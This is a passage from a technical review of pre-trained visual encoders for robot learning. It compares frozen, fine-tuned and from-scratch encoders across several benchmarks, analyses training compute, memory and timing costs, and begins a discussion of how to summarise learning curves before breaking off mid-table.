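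The random-start and fine-tuned transformers differ only in their starting weights, so pre-training improves performance by 18.9 percentage points here, with nearly two thirds of the gain coming from the Long suite. The fine-tuned and frozen transformers start from the same weights, and freezing them lowers performance by 19.8 points. The two effects almost cancel, leaving the frozen transformer 0.9 points behind the one trained from scratch. A comparison of only those two would have looked like a tie, and readers could easily have concluded that DINOv2's pre-training is useless for these tasks.

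The estimate for freezing may also include the effect of freezing the text encoder, which the standard version trains. Chen and colleagues list only the resampler, the action generator and a small language adapter as trained in the frozen version, though this list may be incomplete. The effect of freezing the text encoder is probably small, since another study, described below, found no benefit from fine-tuning its text encoder.

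Comparing the two randomly initialized networks isolates the effect of architecture, and the ResNet leads by 4.0 points. Architecture here includes the number of features, because the ResNet passes 49 per image to the resampler and the transformer passes 256. Between the two pre-trained networks, the transformer leads by 22.5 points, but this gap can't be attributed to architecture alone because the kind of pre-training also differs.

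The comparison lacks a control transformer pre-trained on labelled images, as the ResNet was. *Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance* provides the nearest substitute, fine-tuning several transformers on 50 Meta-World tasks. The one pre-trained with labels reached 68.3%, while DINOv2 reached 76.7%, so the kind of pre-training seems to matter. But this experiment included no transformer trained from scratch, so it doesn't show how much pre-training with labels adds.

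Pre-training lowered the ResNet's average by 7.6 points, with all of the loss on the Goal suite. The average over the other three suites rose from 85.2% to 87.0%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the pre-trained ResNet lacks fine visual detail. The coarse grid of 49 features can't explain the loss, because the random-start ResNet has the same grid and scored almost twice as high on Goal. Each version was trained with only one seed, so the loss could also come from an unlucky run.

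They also tried to explain the results with a probe, a small network that predicts the expert's next movements from each policy's visual features. Its accuracy, measured as $R^2$, is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always predicting the average movement. Fine-tuning raised $R^2$ from 0.24 to 0.81, which fits the higher success rate. But the random-start ResNet succeeded more often than the pre-trained one despite a lower $R^2$ (0.54 against 0.73), so features that worked better for the probe did not always lead to better control.

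### Why 78% is not the limit for learning from scratch

The 18.9-point gain shows how much DINOv2's weights add to this particular policy, but it doesn't show that LIBERO requires pre-training. *MINERVA* (Sendai, Matsushima and Iwasawa, 2026) trained a family of convolutional policies from scratch on the same 40 tasks. One with 0.54 million parameters reached 95.1%, and one with 9.7 million reached 97.5%, slightly above CoRP.

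Their recipe differs from CoRP's in many ways. They cropped the training images at random, while Chen and colleagues mention no augmentation. Their policy takes two successive observations as input and plans again at every step, whereas CoRP carries out all 12 movements before taking a new observation. It also receives a task number instead of a written instruction. Any of these differences could have raised the from-scratch score, and the two papers don't show which did. They do show that training a transformer from random weights with settings chosen for a pre-trained one underestimates how well learning from scratch can work. LIBERO also tests policies in the scenes they were trained on, and Sendai and colleagues argue that memorisation is enough for much of the benchmark.

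Training with new seeds changed their average by about one point in either direction. Less successful policies may vary more, but CoRP's effects of 19 and 20 points are unlikely to be due to chance. The four-point gap between the randomly initialized networks is less certain.

### One policy design for twenty encoders

*HIVE-Bench* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether freezing other encoders also hurts performance. Each of 20 pre-trained encoders was connected to a new policy head of the same design, trained for the same number of updates. The 24 simulated tasks come from RoboCasa, where a humanoid works in kitchens, and RoboTwin, where a two-armed robot handles objects on cluttered tables. The head reads all the patch features of every camera image. It has 139 million parameters for most encoders and up to 156 million for those with wider features.

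Five of the encoders were also fine-tuned, at a tenth of the head's learning rate. VGGT-Ω was trained to recover three-dimensional structure from images, and SigLIP2 was trained to match images with text. The table shows success rates in percent, with a separate policy for each RoboCasa task and one policy for all twelve RoboTwin tasks.

| Encoder | RoboCasa, frozen | RoboCasa, fine-tuned | RoboTwin, frozen | RoboTwin, fine-tuned |
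|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGT-Ω | 43.17 | 50.94 | 50.00 | 76.06 |
| DINOv2 | 37.33 | 39.72 | 49.39 | 51.61 |
| DINOv3 | 32.50 | 41.94 | 30.44 | 48.61 |
| VC-1 | 32.61 | 38.78 | 25.06 | 44.00 |
| SigLIP2 | 29.78 | 30.89 | 44.22 | 48.72 |

Fine-tuning helped in all ten cases, by 1.11 to 26.06 points. If it made no difference, all ten would improve by chance about once in a thousand times. The smallest gains are individually uncertain because each version was trained only once.

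The gains from fine-tuning also vary widely between encoders, so frozen scores poorly predict the differences that remain afterwards. On RoboTwin, frozen DINOv2 leads DINOv3 by 19 points, but the fine-tuned versions are only three points apart. *Atomic Policy* (2026) reports a similar change on its tabletop task, where updating all twelve encoder layers instead of only the top four raised CLIP from 40.0% to 64.0% and DINOv3 from 27.5% to the same 64.0%. VGGT-Ω is the exception because it was already ahead on RoboTwin and gained the most from fine-tuning.

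In *Decoupling Vision, Language, and Action for Efficient Multi-Task Robot Policies*, Sun, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared frozen and fine-tuned versions of a DINOv3 convolutional network, keeping everything else the same. On 18 RoboCasa tasks, the frozen version succeeded in 32.6% of episodes and the fine-tuned version in 55.6%. This and three other fine-tuned encoders all scored between 51.8% and 55.6%, so among these networks the choice of encoder mattered much less than whether to train it. Fine-tuning the text encoder made no measurable difference (55.1% against 55.6%). Sun and colleagues suggest that the image encoder benefits from training because web pictures don't contain the robot's gripper and workspace, while the text encoder doesn't because the instructions are ordinary English. They trained each version only once, but the 23-point gap between the frozen and fine-tuned image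 encoders is large.

None of these three studies trained an encoder from random weights. They measure the cost of freezing and leave open how much pre-training contributed.

How much performance drops when the encoder is frozen also depends on the rest of the policy. Freezing DINOv2 lowered performance by 19.8 points in CoRP but only about two in HIVE-Bench. Differences in the tasks and in the size of the DINOv2 model are likely reasons for the gap. The size of the trainable head is also likely to matter, since CoRP's action generator has 12 million parameters, less than a tenth of the head in HIVE-Bench. A large head can learn to extract useful information from unsuitable features, while a small one depends more on the encoder to adapt. A comparison with learning from scratch could therefore favour or disfavour the frozen encoder depending on the size of the head.

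### How features reach the policy

An encoder's score depends on what happens to its features before the policy reads them. Many earlier evaluations averaged all the patch features of an image into a single list:

$$\bar{z} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} z_i$$

Here $z_i$ contains the features of patch $i$, and $N$ is 256 for DINOv2. Rearranging the patches doesn't change the average, so the average preserves position only to the extent that each patch's features encode it. An object that covers two patches contributes less than one percent to the average. This may be harmless for classifying photographs, but a robot needs to know where objects such as handles are.

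When Liang and colleagues replaced the separate features with this average and retrained the head, DINOv2 fell from 32.28% to 9.94% on RoboCasa and DINOv3 from 31.22% to 6.44%. These scores are for one policy trained on all twelve tasks. Success dropped in 23 of the 24 combinations of encoder and task. DINOv2 ranked third of the 20 encoders with separate features, but its score with averaged features would have put it below CLIP, which was last with 11.44%. The encoder weights were the same in both cases, but a reader who saw only the lower score would probably blame DINOv2's pre-training.

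The choice of layer can have a similar effect. Qwen3-VL, a model that processes images and text together, ranked fourteenth on RoboCasa when the policy used features from the model's last layer. Using layer 16 instead added 10.66 points and moved it up to fifth place. The same change made almost no difference on RoboTwin.

But passing on more features isn't always better. When Chen and colleagues removed the resampler and gave the action generator all 256 features per image, success fell from 97.0% to 83.2%, mostly because of a drop on the Goal suite. The resampler had been selecting different visual details for different instructions. Averaging also reduces the information, but in the same way for every task.

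This matters for comparisons with learning from scratch because a trainable encoder can adapt to how it is connected to the policy. If the policy receives only an average of the features, training can make the encoder represent positions in those features. A frozen encoder cannot adapt, so an unsuitable connection probably reduces its performance more. This may be why the frozen transformers tested by Williams and Polydoros, which output one vector per image, did so badly at pushing a small puck.

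### When fine-tuning makes things worse

The consistent gains in HIVE-Bench came with a low learning rate and 500 or 1,000 demonstrations per task. In an earlier experiment with 100 demonstrations per task, Hansen and colleagues found that fine-tuning could considerably hurt performance. They continued training PVR, MVP and R3M on the two Adroit tasks by behaviour cloning, with and without random shifts. The table shows success rates (%) averaged over five training seeds.

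| Encoder | Frozen, no shifts | Fine-tuned, no shifts | Fine-tuned, with shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PVR | 52.9 | 50.5 | 65.0 |
| MVP | 44.0 | 18.7 | 31.1 |
| R3M | 64.0 | 55.5 | 80.5 |

Without shifts, fine-tuning lowered all three scores, though PVR's drop is within the error margins. With shifts, PVR scored 12.1 points higher than its frozen version and R3M 16.5 points higher, but MVP still scored 12.9 points lower. Hansen and colleagues attribute MVP's result to the difficulty of training transformers. DINOv2 is also a transformer, yet it improved with fine-tuning in both CoRP and HIVE-Bench, so this difficulty is not universal.

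The table has no frozen encoder with shifts, so the gains for PVR and R3M combine the effects of shifts and fine-tuning, and part of them might have appeared without fine-tuning. Among the encoders that kept learning, shifts alone added 14.5 points for PVR, 12.4 for MVP and 25.0 for R3M. PVR's fine-tuned score has a printed margin of ±0.0, which is hard to believe for five separate runs.

Fine-tuned R3M beat the small from-scratch network by 17 points when both were trained on shifted images, although frozen R3M had only tied with it. CoRP shows the same pattern, but the evidence for pre-training is weaker here because R3M is also a much larger network. Training a ResNet-50 from random weights on shifted images would have shown how much of the gain came from pre-training.

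Fine-tuning also involves choosing how far to move the weights. *Latent RL Priors for Data-Efficient Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) tested encoder learning rates from zero (a frozen encoder) upwards. Small updates improved precise object alignment, but larger ones made it worse. *Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance* needed a learning rate of one millionth to keep training stable. A fine-tuning run may therefore fail more because of the learning rate than because of the pre-trained weights.

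Arnold and Sha found that an agent trained by reinforcement learning on frozen features did worse than one trained from scratch, even though the features contained all the information the task required. The task was a simple game in which a block has to jump when it is 14 pixels from an obstacle. A linear model could predict this distance from the frozen features with an error below one pixel, and could also predict the best action every time.

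Arnold and Sha's explanation is that fine-tuning arranges the information more usefully. For each game image, they found the five images with the most similar features and checked whether these required the same action. The actions matched in 91.4% of cases with the frozen encoder and 98.8% with the fine-tuned one. The policy head can choose the right action more easily when images with similar features require the same action. The early layers needed little of this rearrangement, and Arnold and Sha could keep them frozen without loss.

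### What a frozen-only comparison says about pre-training

If a frozen encoder beats a strong from-scratch baseline, its pre-trained features are useful for the task as they stand. A tie or a loss shows only that this encoder, frozen and connected in this way, offers no advantage in success. The same weights might still be an excellent starting point for fine-tuning. Hansen and colleagues' result for frozen encoders doesn't rule out a large benefit from pre-training, and they themselves recommend fine-tuning. However, fine-tuning can also score lower than freezing, as MVP shows.

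Similarly, the pre-trained encoder that performs best when frozen may not be the best after fine-tuning. On Meta-World, a frozen transformer pre-trained with labels beat frozen CLIP by 65.0% to 56.2%, but after both were fine-tuned, CLIP led by 76.5% to 68.3%.

Frozen encoders are still worth testing because one frozen network can serve many tasks, whereas fine-tuning produces a separate copy for each. Hansen and colleagues consider this reuse, and the lower training compute it allows, the main benefit of frozen models. For a robot that has to run several policies on one small processor, the frozen score is the relevant one even if fine-tuning would raise it.

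Frozen encoders are also useful for diagnosis because their features don't change from task to task. Researchers can measure once what an encoder captures and compare the result with the success of many policies. *Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance* did this by predicting object positions, shapes and other scene properties from the features. Across four simulated settings, prediction accuracy had an average correlation of 0.75 with policy success. For a ResNet on Meta-World, the measurement took four minutes, while training and testing a policy took about 30 hours.

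Such measurements don't reliably predict the benefit of fine-tuning. Liang and colleagues tested how well a small network could recover the robot's commanded movement from an encoder's features. On RoboTwin, frozen encoders with lower errors tended to produce more successful policies (rank correlation −0.75). But the errors measured with frozen encoders did not predict how the five encoders ranked after fine-tuning.

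## Measurements of compute cost for frozen and trainable parts

Freezing an encoder often lowers the success rate, so the main argument for it is that it saves compute. In theory, the saving can be several hundredfold. Measured savings are usually smaller, and sometimes there are none, because a frozen encoder tends to be much larger than the network it replaces and because training involves more than running the encoder.

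### Counting the passes

In a forward pass, the encoder turns an image into features. A trainable encoder also needs a backward pass, which works out how to change each weight to reduce the error. At every layer, the backward pass computes one gradient for the layer's weights and another for its input, which the previous layer needs for its calculation. Each gradient takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass through that layer. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Computational Efficiency in Visual Reinforcement Learning via Stored Embeddings*, therefore count a backward pass as two forward passes.

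Each update takes as much compute as three forward passes per image with a trainable encoder, but only one with a frozen encoder, because the backward pass can stop at the policy head. If the images never change, the frozen features don't either, so a program can compute them once and store them for reuse. The encoder then needs only one forward pass per image for the whole of training.

For $N$ images seen $E$ times each, with $f$ as the cost of one forward pass, the totals are

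$$C_{trainable} = 3NEf, \qquad C_{frozen} = NEf, \qquad C_{stored} = Nf$$

All three cases train the policy head, which adds about $3NEh$, where $h$ is the compute for one forward pass of the head. With the same encoder architecture, freezing the encoder cuts its compute by a factor of 3, and also storing its features cuts it by a factor of $3E$ in total.

But from-scratch baselines are often much smaller than pre-trained encoders. If the small trainable encoder costs $s$ per forward pass and the large frozen one costs $p$, freezing without storage saves arithmetic only when $p < 3s$. With storage, the condition is

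$$E > \frac{p}{3s}$$

This example uses 10,000 images, each seen 100 times. ViT-B/16, a transformer with 87 million parameters, needs 17.63 billion operations per image according to Dehghani and colleagues, who count a multiplication and the following addition as one operation. The five-layer convolutional encoder that Hansen and colleagues trained from scratch needs about 49 million operations per image, estimated from its layer sizes.

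| Encoder | Formula | Total (trillion operations) |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, trainable | $3NEp$ | 52,900 |
| ViT-B/16, frozen | $NEp$ | 17,600 |
| ViT-B/16, frozen with stored features | $Np$ | 176 |
| Five-layer convolutional, trainable | $3NEs$ | 148 |

With stored features, using the frozen transformer takes 1/300 of the compute needed to train it, but still slightly more than training the small network from scratch. The frozen transformer and the small network take equal compute at about 120 passes over the data. Without stored features, the frozen transformer takes 119 times as much compute as the small network, and more passes don't lower that ratio.

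The number of passes also depends on the dataset. When *Standing on Open Shoulders* adapted DINOv2 to wildlife pictures, using 10% of the data only halved the training time, from 44 minutes to 22. The smaller dataset needed 30 to 38 passes, compared with 17 to 24 for the full one, and validation and saving the model added a fixed amount of time to every pass.

### When stored features stop working

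Stored features are valid only for the exact image that produced them. Random shifts and colour changes create a new image at every update, so the encoder has to run again and its compute returns to $NEf$. Storing features for $K$ altered copies of each image reduces this to $KNf$ if $K$ is smaller than $E$, but it takes $K$ times the storage and limits the policy to $K$ variants of each image. Chen, Lee and colleagues found four copies enough in most of their experiments.

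*La-JEPA* (2026), which trains compact robot policies on a frozen video encoder, used stored features for most of its design studies. The final policies use augmentation and a small trainable addition to the encoder, so training them means encoding the observations again at every step. Only the features for the training targets are still read from storage, because they come from unaltered future frames. The training compute measured during development therefore doesn't apply to the final policies.

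Giving up augmentation can also lower accuracy. *Privacy Beyond Pixels* (2025) trained a model to recognise human actions from the features of a frozen video encoder. The one-time encoding of the dataset took 4 minutes and training on the stored features took 1.4 minutes, but training on the raw videos with mild augmentation gave better results.

The time saved also depends on how much of each update the encoder accounts for. *An Empirical Study of Data-Loading Bottlenecks (and Non-Bottlenecks) in Robotic Imitation Learning* (2026) stored the features for ACT, a policy that predicts a series of movements at once, which made training only 1.3 to 1.5 times faster. Averaging the features over the image made training another 2.5 times faster, but HIVE-Bench found that such averaging can remove most of a policy's success. The policy trained on stored features failed in all 25 test episodes, and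 so did a standard ACT policy with a trainable encoder after similarly short training, so the test can't show whether stored features affect success.

*Slow-Feature Goal Scoring for Planning and Steering Manipulation Policies with World Models* (2026) reports that storing the features of 50 demonstrations saved time but gave a worse policy that failed to generalise. It suggests that the policy head memorised which movement belonged to which stored feature. Freezing the encoder or using so little data is a more likely cause than storage itself, because recomputing the features of an unaltered image gives the same numbers apart from rounding. With the same frozen encoder and 10,000 episodes of undirected play, a related policy performed best on a drawer-opening task.

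In reinforcement learning, the images aren't available in advance. The agent must encode every new frame before it can act, whether or not the encoder is trainable. Storage can then only avoid repeated work during updates. If an agent makes one update on $b$ stored frames per environment step, and each update runs the encoder once per frame, the encoder's cost per step is

$$f + 3bf \;\; \text{(trainable)}, \qquad f + bf \;\; \text{(frozen)}, \qquad f \;\; \text{(frozen, stored)}$$

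With 256 frames per update, these come to 769, 257 and 1 forward passes.

PPO, the algorithm used in the MVP experiments, reuses data much less. It collects a batch of experience, makes a few passes over it and discards it. *One Phase Is Enough* (2026) trains robot policies in simulation with PPO and points out that a frozen encoder can process each frame once and reuse the features in every pass. With five passes, the encoder's work per frame falls from 16 forward passes to one. However, the frozen encoder may easily need 16 times as much compute per forward pass as a small convolutional network.

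### Measured times

Hansen and colleagues timed the from-scratch network with random shifts against the frozen encoders in behaviour cloning and reinforcement learning. For behaviour cloning, they stored the frozen encoders' features in advance.

| Measurement | From scratch | Fastest frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning, Adroit (seconds per iteration) | 0.263 | 0.003 |
| Behaviour cloning, DMControl (seconds per iteration) | 0.270 | 0.006 |
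| Running the policy, Adroit (seconds per episode) | 1.61 | 2.66 |
| Running the policy, DMControl (seconds per episode) | 3.81 | 11.00 |
| DrQ-v2 training (seconds per 1,000 frames) | 10.20 | 13.00 |
| PPO training (seconds per iteration) | 19.40 | 11.90 |

In behaviour cloning, a training iteration is 88 times faster with stored features on Adroit and 45 times faster on DMControl. After training, the large encoder has to process each new image the robot sees, so a DMControl episode takes almost three times as long as with the from-scratch network. In reinforcement learning, where acting is part of training, the frozen encoder is 27% slower with DrQ-v2 and 39% faster with PPO. DrQ-v2 also favoured the from-scratch network because it used small images, which had to be enlarged for the frozen encoders.

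Comparing only training time can leave out a lot, because slower testing can use up the time a frozen encoder saves in training. At the DMControl speeds in the table, running the 5,000 test episodes of the original behaviour-cloning protocol one after another would take 15.3 hours with the frozen encoder and 5.3 hours with the small network. The frozen encoder saves 0.264 seconds per training iteration, so it would take about 136,000 iterations to make up the difference. Running episodes in parallel would shorten both test times.

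The right-hand column of the timing table gives the shortest time among PVR, MVP and R3M without naming the encoder. The same paper's main results table gives the highest score among the three, so the time and the score may belong to different encoders. If MVP was the fastest, for example, no single encoder has both the 0.003-second time and R3M's much higher success rate on Adroit.

This matters most for the PPO result, because the other two encoders could be slower than the one listed, perhaps even slower than learning from scratch. With DrQ-v2, the fastest frozen encoder is slower than the small network, so the other two are too. The gap in behaviour cloning is probably too wide for the choice of encoder to matter.

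Time per iteration also does not measure how many iterations a method needs. Dehghani and colleagues warn against claims that one method performs almost as well as another with much less training compute, because the method that used more compute may never have been tuned for speed. A from-scratch network that trains for 100 epochs might have come close to its final score much earlier.

The episodes are slower because the encoder is large, not because it is frozen. Sun and colleagues measured their robot policy with a frozen and a fine-tuned version of the same DINOv3 network. Both could choose actions 162.7 times per second and used 2.07 joules of processor energy each time. The figures match because, after training, the two versions perform the same arithmetic with different weights.

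Freezing can speed up a running policy when part of its input stays the same. The policy of Sun and colleagues also contains a frozen text encoder with 222 million parameters. This encoder needs to run only when the instruction changes, and reusing its output shortens each decision from 10.4 to 6.1 milliseconds. The vision encoder's output can't be reused in this way because the camera image keeps changing.

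### Memory and trainable parameters

Off-policy reinforcement learning keeps past experience in a replay buffer, usually as images. Williams and Polydoros calculated that one million uncompressed colour images, at one byte per colour value, take 21.17 gigabytes at 84 by 84 pixels, 37.63 at 112 by 112, and 150.53 at 224 by 224. For DINOv2 and VC-1, they instead stored 768 numbers per frame. At four bytes per number, a million frames take about 3.1 gigabytes at any image resolution.

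This saving depends on keeping a single list of features per image. Storing the features of all 256 DINOv2 patches takes 256 times as much space, or 786 gigabytes for a million frames. The images themselves would need less than a fifth of that. Robot policies have been found to do much better with separate patch features, so saving memory this way comes at the expense of performance. As a compromise, *La-JEPA* combined neighbouring features before storing them, which reduced the stored data fourfold.

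An agent with a frozen encoder can also have more trainable parameters than one trained from scratch. In the same study, the agent with a frozen ResNet18 had 107 million, against 16 million for the agent trained from scratch, because a trainable projection layer connects every number in the ResNet18's feature grid to every output of the layer. Doubling the image's width and height quadruples the size of the grid and raises the agent's total to 416 million. These two totals imply that the projection layer holds about 103 million of the original 107 million.

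The agent with DINOv2 had 4.8 million trainable parameters at either resolution, because its encoder always passed 768 numbers to the trainable layers. During training, a frozen weight needs memory only for its value, while a trainable weight also needs memory for its gradient and the optimiser's records of past gradients. An agent with a small frozen encoder and a huge projection layer can therefore use more memory for its weights during training than one with a large frozen encoder and a small head.

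### Freezing during training and moving the encoder

Chen, Lee and colleagues combined learning from scratch with freezing in a method called SEER. The agent first trains a small convolutional encoder on the task. After a set number of steps, it freezes the encoder, replaces the images in the replay buffer with their features, and keeps training the rest of the network. The researchers expected this to work because a network's early layers tend to settle first. In their agents, the image regions that most activated the encoder changed considerably during the first fifth of training and little afterwards.

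SEER was added to two reinforcement learning methods, CURL on DMControl and Rainbow on Atari video games. After the same 45 trillion operations, Rainbow scored higher with SEER than without it on all eight games. Its average score over five runs rose from 146 to 277 on BankHeist and from 2,326 to 4,124 on Qbert. After an equal number of environment steps, the versions with and without SEER performed about the same, so SEER saved computation but did not make better use of the data.

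Stored features took roughly a twelfth as much memory as images on DMControl and a third as much on Atari, so a replay buffer of fixed size could hold more experience. With only 0.07 gigabytes available, storing features instead of images raised the score on CrazyClimber from 10,498 to 17,620 but did not improve the score on BankHeist. The benefit depends on memory being scarce, because ordinary buffers for these tasks are already large enough.

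There is little evidence on how much actual time SEER saves. Chen, Lee and colleagues measured time on only one game, using machines that were also running other jobs, and describe the gain as less noticeable than the gain in FLOPs. Simulating the game takes the same time with or without SEER. They also report SEER's best result among several freezing times, which gives it a tuning advantage over the unmodified agents, though the results were similar on the one game where they compared three freezing times.

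SEER suggests that reducing training compute does not require outside data. An encoder trained on the task itself can also provide stored features for most of a run. It has to be trained before it is frozen, since SEER reports that freezing an encoder with random weights is ineffective.

Running the frozen encoder on a separate processor can also reduce the load on the graphics processor. Yun, Won and Moon (2026), in *NPU Offloading of a Frozen Visual Encoder for Robot Policy Training*, used an NPU, a low-power chip for neural networks. Their policy makes two simulated robot arms pass a cube from one to the other. They first trained the whole policy, then froze its 28.8-million-parameter encoder and trained a new 22.7-million-parameter action generator. The graphics processor updated the action generator while the NPU encoded the next batch of images with less precise arithmetic.

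They compared four ways of dividing the work between the graphics processor and an NPU with a version that ran entirely on the graphics processor, using three training seeds for each. Moving more layers to the NPU saved more energy but made training slower. Energy per training sample fell by 17.1% to 27.9%, and training time rose by 15.2% to 37.7%. Peak memory on the graphics processor fell by about 20%. The success rate was 93.3% without the NPU and 91.4% to 92.9% with it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance with three seeds. The energy figures cover only the two processor boards, so the saving for the whole computer may differ.

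Yun and colleagues ran the encoder at every step because each batch contains different images. But their dataset has 20,000 frames, so 30,000 updates with eight samples each would use every frame about 12 times. Unless the images were randomly altered, storing the features would have avoided about eleven twelfths of the encoder's computation. Their action generator uses the output of several encoder layers, and storing all the data the NPU sent in the most extensive version would take about 61 gigabytes. This fits on an ordinary disk, although reading it might slow training.

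### Parameters, FLOPs and seconds

The costs reported so far use different units, and the ranking of the same models can depend on the unit. Dehghani and colleagues show this with four versions of one transformer that divide a 224-pixel image into patches of different sizes.

| Patch width (pixels) | Parameters (millions) | Billion operations per image | Milliseconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
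| 8 | 86.5 | 78.54 | 7.17 |
| 16 | 86.6 | 17.63 | 1.30 |
| 32 | 88.2 | 4.42 | 0.39 |
| 64 | 95.3 | 0.93 | 0.11 |

The version with the most parameters is the fastest. A transformer applies the same weights to every patch, so dividing an image into smaller patches adds arithmetic without adding weights. Larger patches contain more pixels, so the first layer needs more weights to process them. From the top row to the bottom row, the parameter count rises by 10% while the number of operations falls by a factor of 84.

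Running time also depends on how the operations are arranged and how much data moves to and from memory, neither of which a FLOP count measures. A graphics processor performs many operations at once, but it must finish one layer before starting the next, so a deep, narrow network can take longer than a shallow, wide one with the same number of operations. Dehghani and colleagues cite a technique that splits large weight matrices into smaller ones. It cuts FLOPs by 75% but can run more slowly on graphics processors, which are better at a few large multiplications than at many small ones.

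Sun and colleagues measured three robot policies on a single workstation and found that their ranking differed by parameter count, time per decision and energy per decision. Octo has the fewest parameters (202 million), followed by TurboVLA (216 million) and ReactVLA (2.24 billion). The order reverses for time per decision, which is 12.3 milliseconds for ReactVLA, 19.5 for TurboVLA and 35.0 for Octo. TurboVLA uses the least energy per decision at 3.06 joules, followed by Octo at 4.88 and ReactVLA at 5.82.

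Counting frozen weights can also reverse a ranking by parameter count. The robot policy in *JEPA Dots* has 16.4 million trainable parameters, about three times as many as the two policies built on frozen V-JEPA 2.1 encoders, which have 5.6 and 5.7 million. When frozen parameters are included, the *JEPA Dots* policy is the smallest of the three, with about 39 million parameters compared with roughly 115 and 333 million.

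A shared training schedule doesn't remove these differences. Liang and colleagues trained every policy in HIVE-Bench for 100,000 updates of 128 samples each. On the kitchen tasks, one update takes between 49.7 and 195.3 trillion operations (TFLOPs), depending on the encoder. With the compute that the least demanding policy uses for 100,000 updates, the policy that needs the most would get only about 25,000. Time per update varies less, from 0.565 to 1.138 seconds, so a whole run takes about 16 to 32 hours.

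V-JEPA 2.1 is the smallest of the 20 encoders, with 80 million parameters. But it produces 576 patch features per image instead of the usual 196 or 256, so its policy needs 83.0 TFLOPs and 0.923 seconds per update. The policy with the one-billion-parameter VGGT-Ω needs more computation (113.3 TFLOPs) but slightly less time (0.869 seconds).

Freezing the encoder can save very little compute when the trainable head is large, as it is in the HIVE-Bench policies that use the least compute. Their encoders are about the size of ViT-B/16, so encoding 128 images takes roughly 4.5 TFLOPs if multiplications and additions count separately, as they seem to in these figures. This is less than a tenth of the 49.7 TFLOPs per update. Most of the rest must come from the head, which has about 139 million parameters and is trained on eight noisy versions of every sample. Making the encoder trainable would add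 the equivalent of two more forward passes, or about 9 TFLOPs, which raises the total by less than a fifth. When Liang and colleagues fine-tuned four encoders of this size on the kitchen tasks, success rose by between 1 and 9 percentage points, so freezing gives up some success for a small saving in compute.

Sharing a policy across tasks saves much more compute. Training one policy for all twelve kitchen tasks takes 100,000 updates, a twelfth of the 1.2 million needed to train a separate policy for each. Averaged over 17 frozen encoders, the shared policy succeeded in 23.6% of episodes, which is 88% of the separate policies' 26.9% success rate.

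Dehghani and colleagues recommend reporting all the available indicators and limiting any claim of efficiency to the hardware and setup used. They also caution that matching compute can be unfair. In one published comparison, researchers shrank a language model to 20 million parameters to match the compute of a 425-million-parameter competitor, which left the smaller model too small to do well. The same could happen to a pre-trained encoder cut down to match the compute of a five-layer network.

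### Who pays for pre-training

None of these figures includes the compute used for pre-training. Researchers can omit it, as Hansen and colleagues do, count it in full, or divide it among the tasks that use the encoder. *Stranger Things* (2026), on recognising objects in unusual surroundings, also omits it, listing downloaded models such as CLIP with zero training compute.

An engineer who can download the weights can reasonably leave out the compute used for pre-training. Leaving it out is harder to justify when claiming that pre-training reduces the total compute needed for robot learning, because that total includes pre-training. A laboratory that trains an encoder for its own robots can reasonably count all of it. But if every user of a public encoder did the same, a thousand studies would together report a thousand pre-training runs when only one took place.

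Dividing the cost avoids this double counting. If pre-training costs $P$, and a task costs $c_{trainable}$ with a trainable encoder and $c_{frozen}$ with a frozen one, the pre-training pays for itself after

$$T^* = \frac{P}{c_{trainable} - c_{frozen}}$$

tasks. If the frozen encoder isn't cheaper per task, no number of tasks is enough.

*DINOv2* reports about 1,000 GPU-hours for fine-tuning its largest model on ImageNet and 22,016 for the pre-training run. Counting forward and backward passes, freezing the model would save roughly two thirds of the fine-tuning time, so the savings would match the pre-training compute after 33 tasks of this size. Storing the frozen model's features would save nearly all of the 1,000 hours and reduce the number of tasks to 22. Training the same network from random weights takes as much compute per image as fine-tuning and usually requires more passes over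 the data, so compared with training from scratch, even fewer tasks would be needed.

Most robot tasks are much smaller. *Stranger Things* trained a linear layer on a frozen 86-million-parameter DINOv3 encoder in about 1.5 GPU-hours and fine-tuned the encoder in about 24. Both runs made 20 passes over the same photographs. Freezing saved about 22.5 GPU-hours, and would probably have saved more if both runs had used the same processors, since the fine-tuning ran on faster ones. The table applies this saving to the pre-training compute from *DINOv2*, *DINOv3* and *Cluster and Predict Latent Patches for Improved Masked Image Modeling*, without adjusting for the type of processor.

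| Encoder | Tasks to repay the final run | Tasks to repay the whole project |
|---|---|---|
| CAPI, ViT-L | about 260 | about 170,000 |
| DINOv2, largest model | about 980 | about 210,000 |
| DINOv3, 7 billion parameters | about 2,700 | about 400,000 |

If the alternative is a small network trained from scratch, whether a frozen model saves enough compute to offset its pre-training depends on the unit, FLOPs or seconds. In the earlier example with 100 passes over the data, the frozen transformer needed slightly more FLOPs than the five-layer network, so it would never offset its pre-training. But Hansen and colleagues measured a saving of 0.26 seconds per iteration. At that rate, a run of 20,000 iterations would save 1.4 hours, and the savings would offset DINOv2's final pre-training run after about 15,000 tasks, if their processor and encoders were comparable to those in that run.

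Nobody knows how many tasks a public encoder will be used for. DINOv3 appeared 28 months after DINOv2, and DINOv2 would have needed about 7,600 tasks a month to offset the whole project's compute in that time. But robot studies from 2026 still use DINOv2, so the number of tasks that share this compute is still growing.

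## Learning curves and data budgets

Pre-training may save task data even where it saves no compute. This matters most on a physical robot, where every attempt takes time and wears the machine. A learning curve, which plots the score against the data used so far, shows this saving. A final score doesn't, because two methods may reach the same score after very different amounts of data. But researchers usually reduce the curve to a single number, and which of two methods ranks higher can depend on how they do this.

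### Four ways to summarise a curve

Let $S(n)$ be a method's average score after $n$ environment steps, in a run of $N$ steps. The simplest summary is the score at a fixed budget $b$, or $S(b)$. Another is the number of steps needed to reach an absolute threshold $\tau$, such as 80% success:

$$n_{\tau} = \min\{n : S(n) \geq \tau\}$$

A relative threshold instead uses a share of the method's own maximum, here 90%:

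$$n_{rel} = \min\{n : S(n) \geq 0.9 \max_{m \leq N} S(m)\}$$

The area under the curve, divided by the length of the run, is the average score during training:

$$A = \frac{1}{N}\int_0^N S(n)\,dn$$

In behaviour cloning, $n$ counts demonstrations, and each point on the curve takes a separate training run.

Suppose agent A improves steadily to 60% success over the first 200,000 steps and then stops improving. Agent B improves half as fast but keeps improving until it reaches 90% at 600,000 steps. Both runs last one million steps, and the curves cross at 400,000.

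| Measure | Agent A | Agent B | Better agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score after 200,000 steps | 60% | 30% | A |
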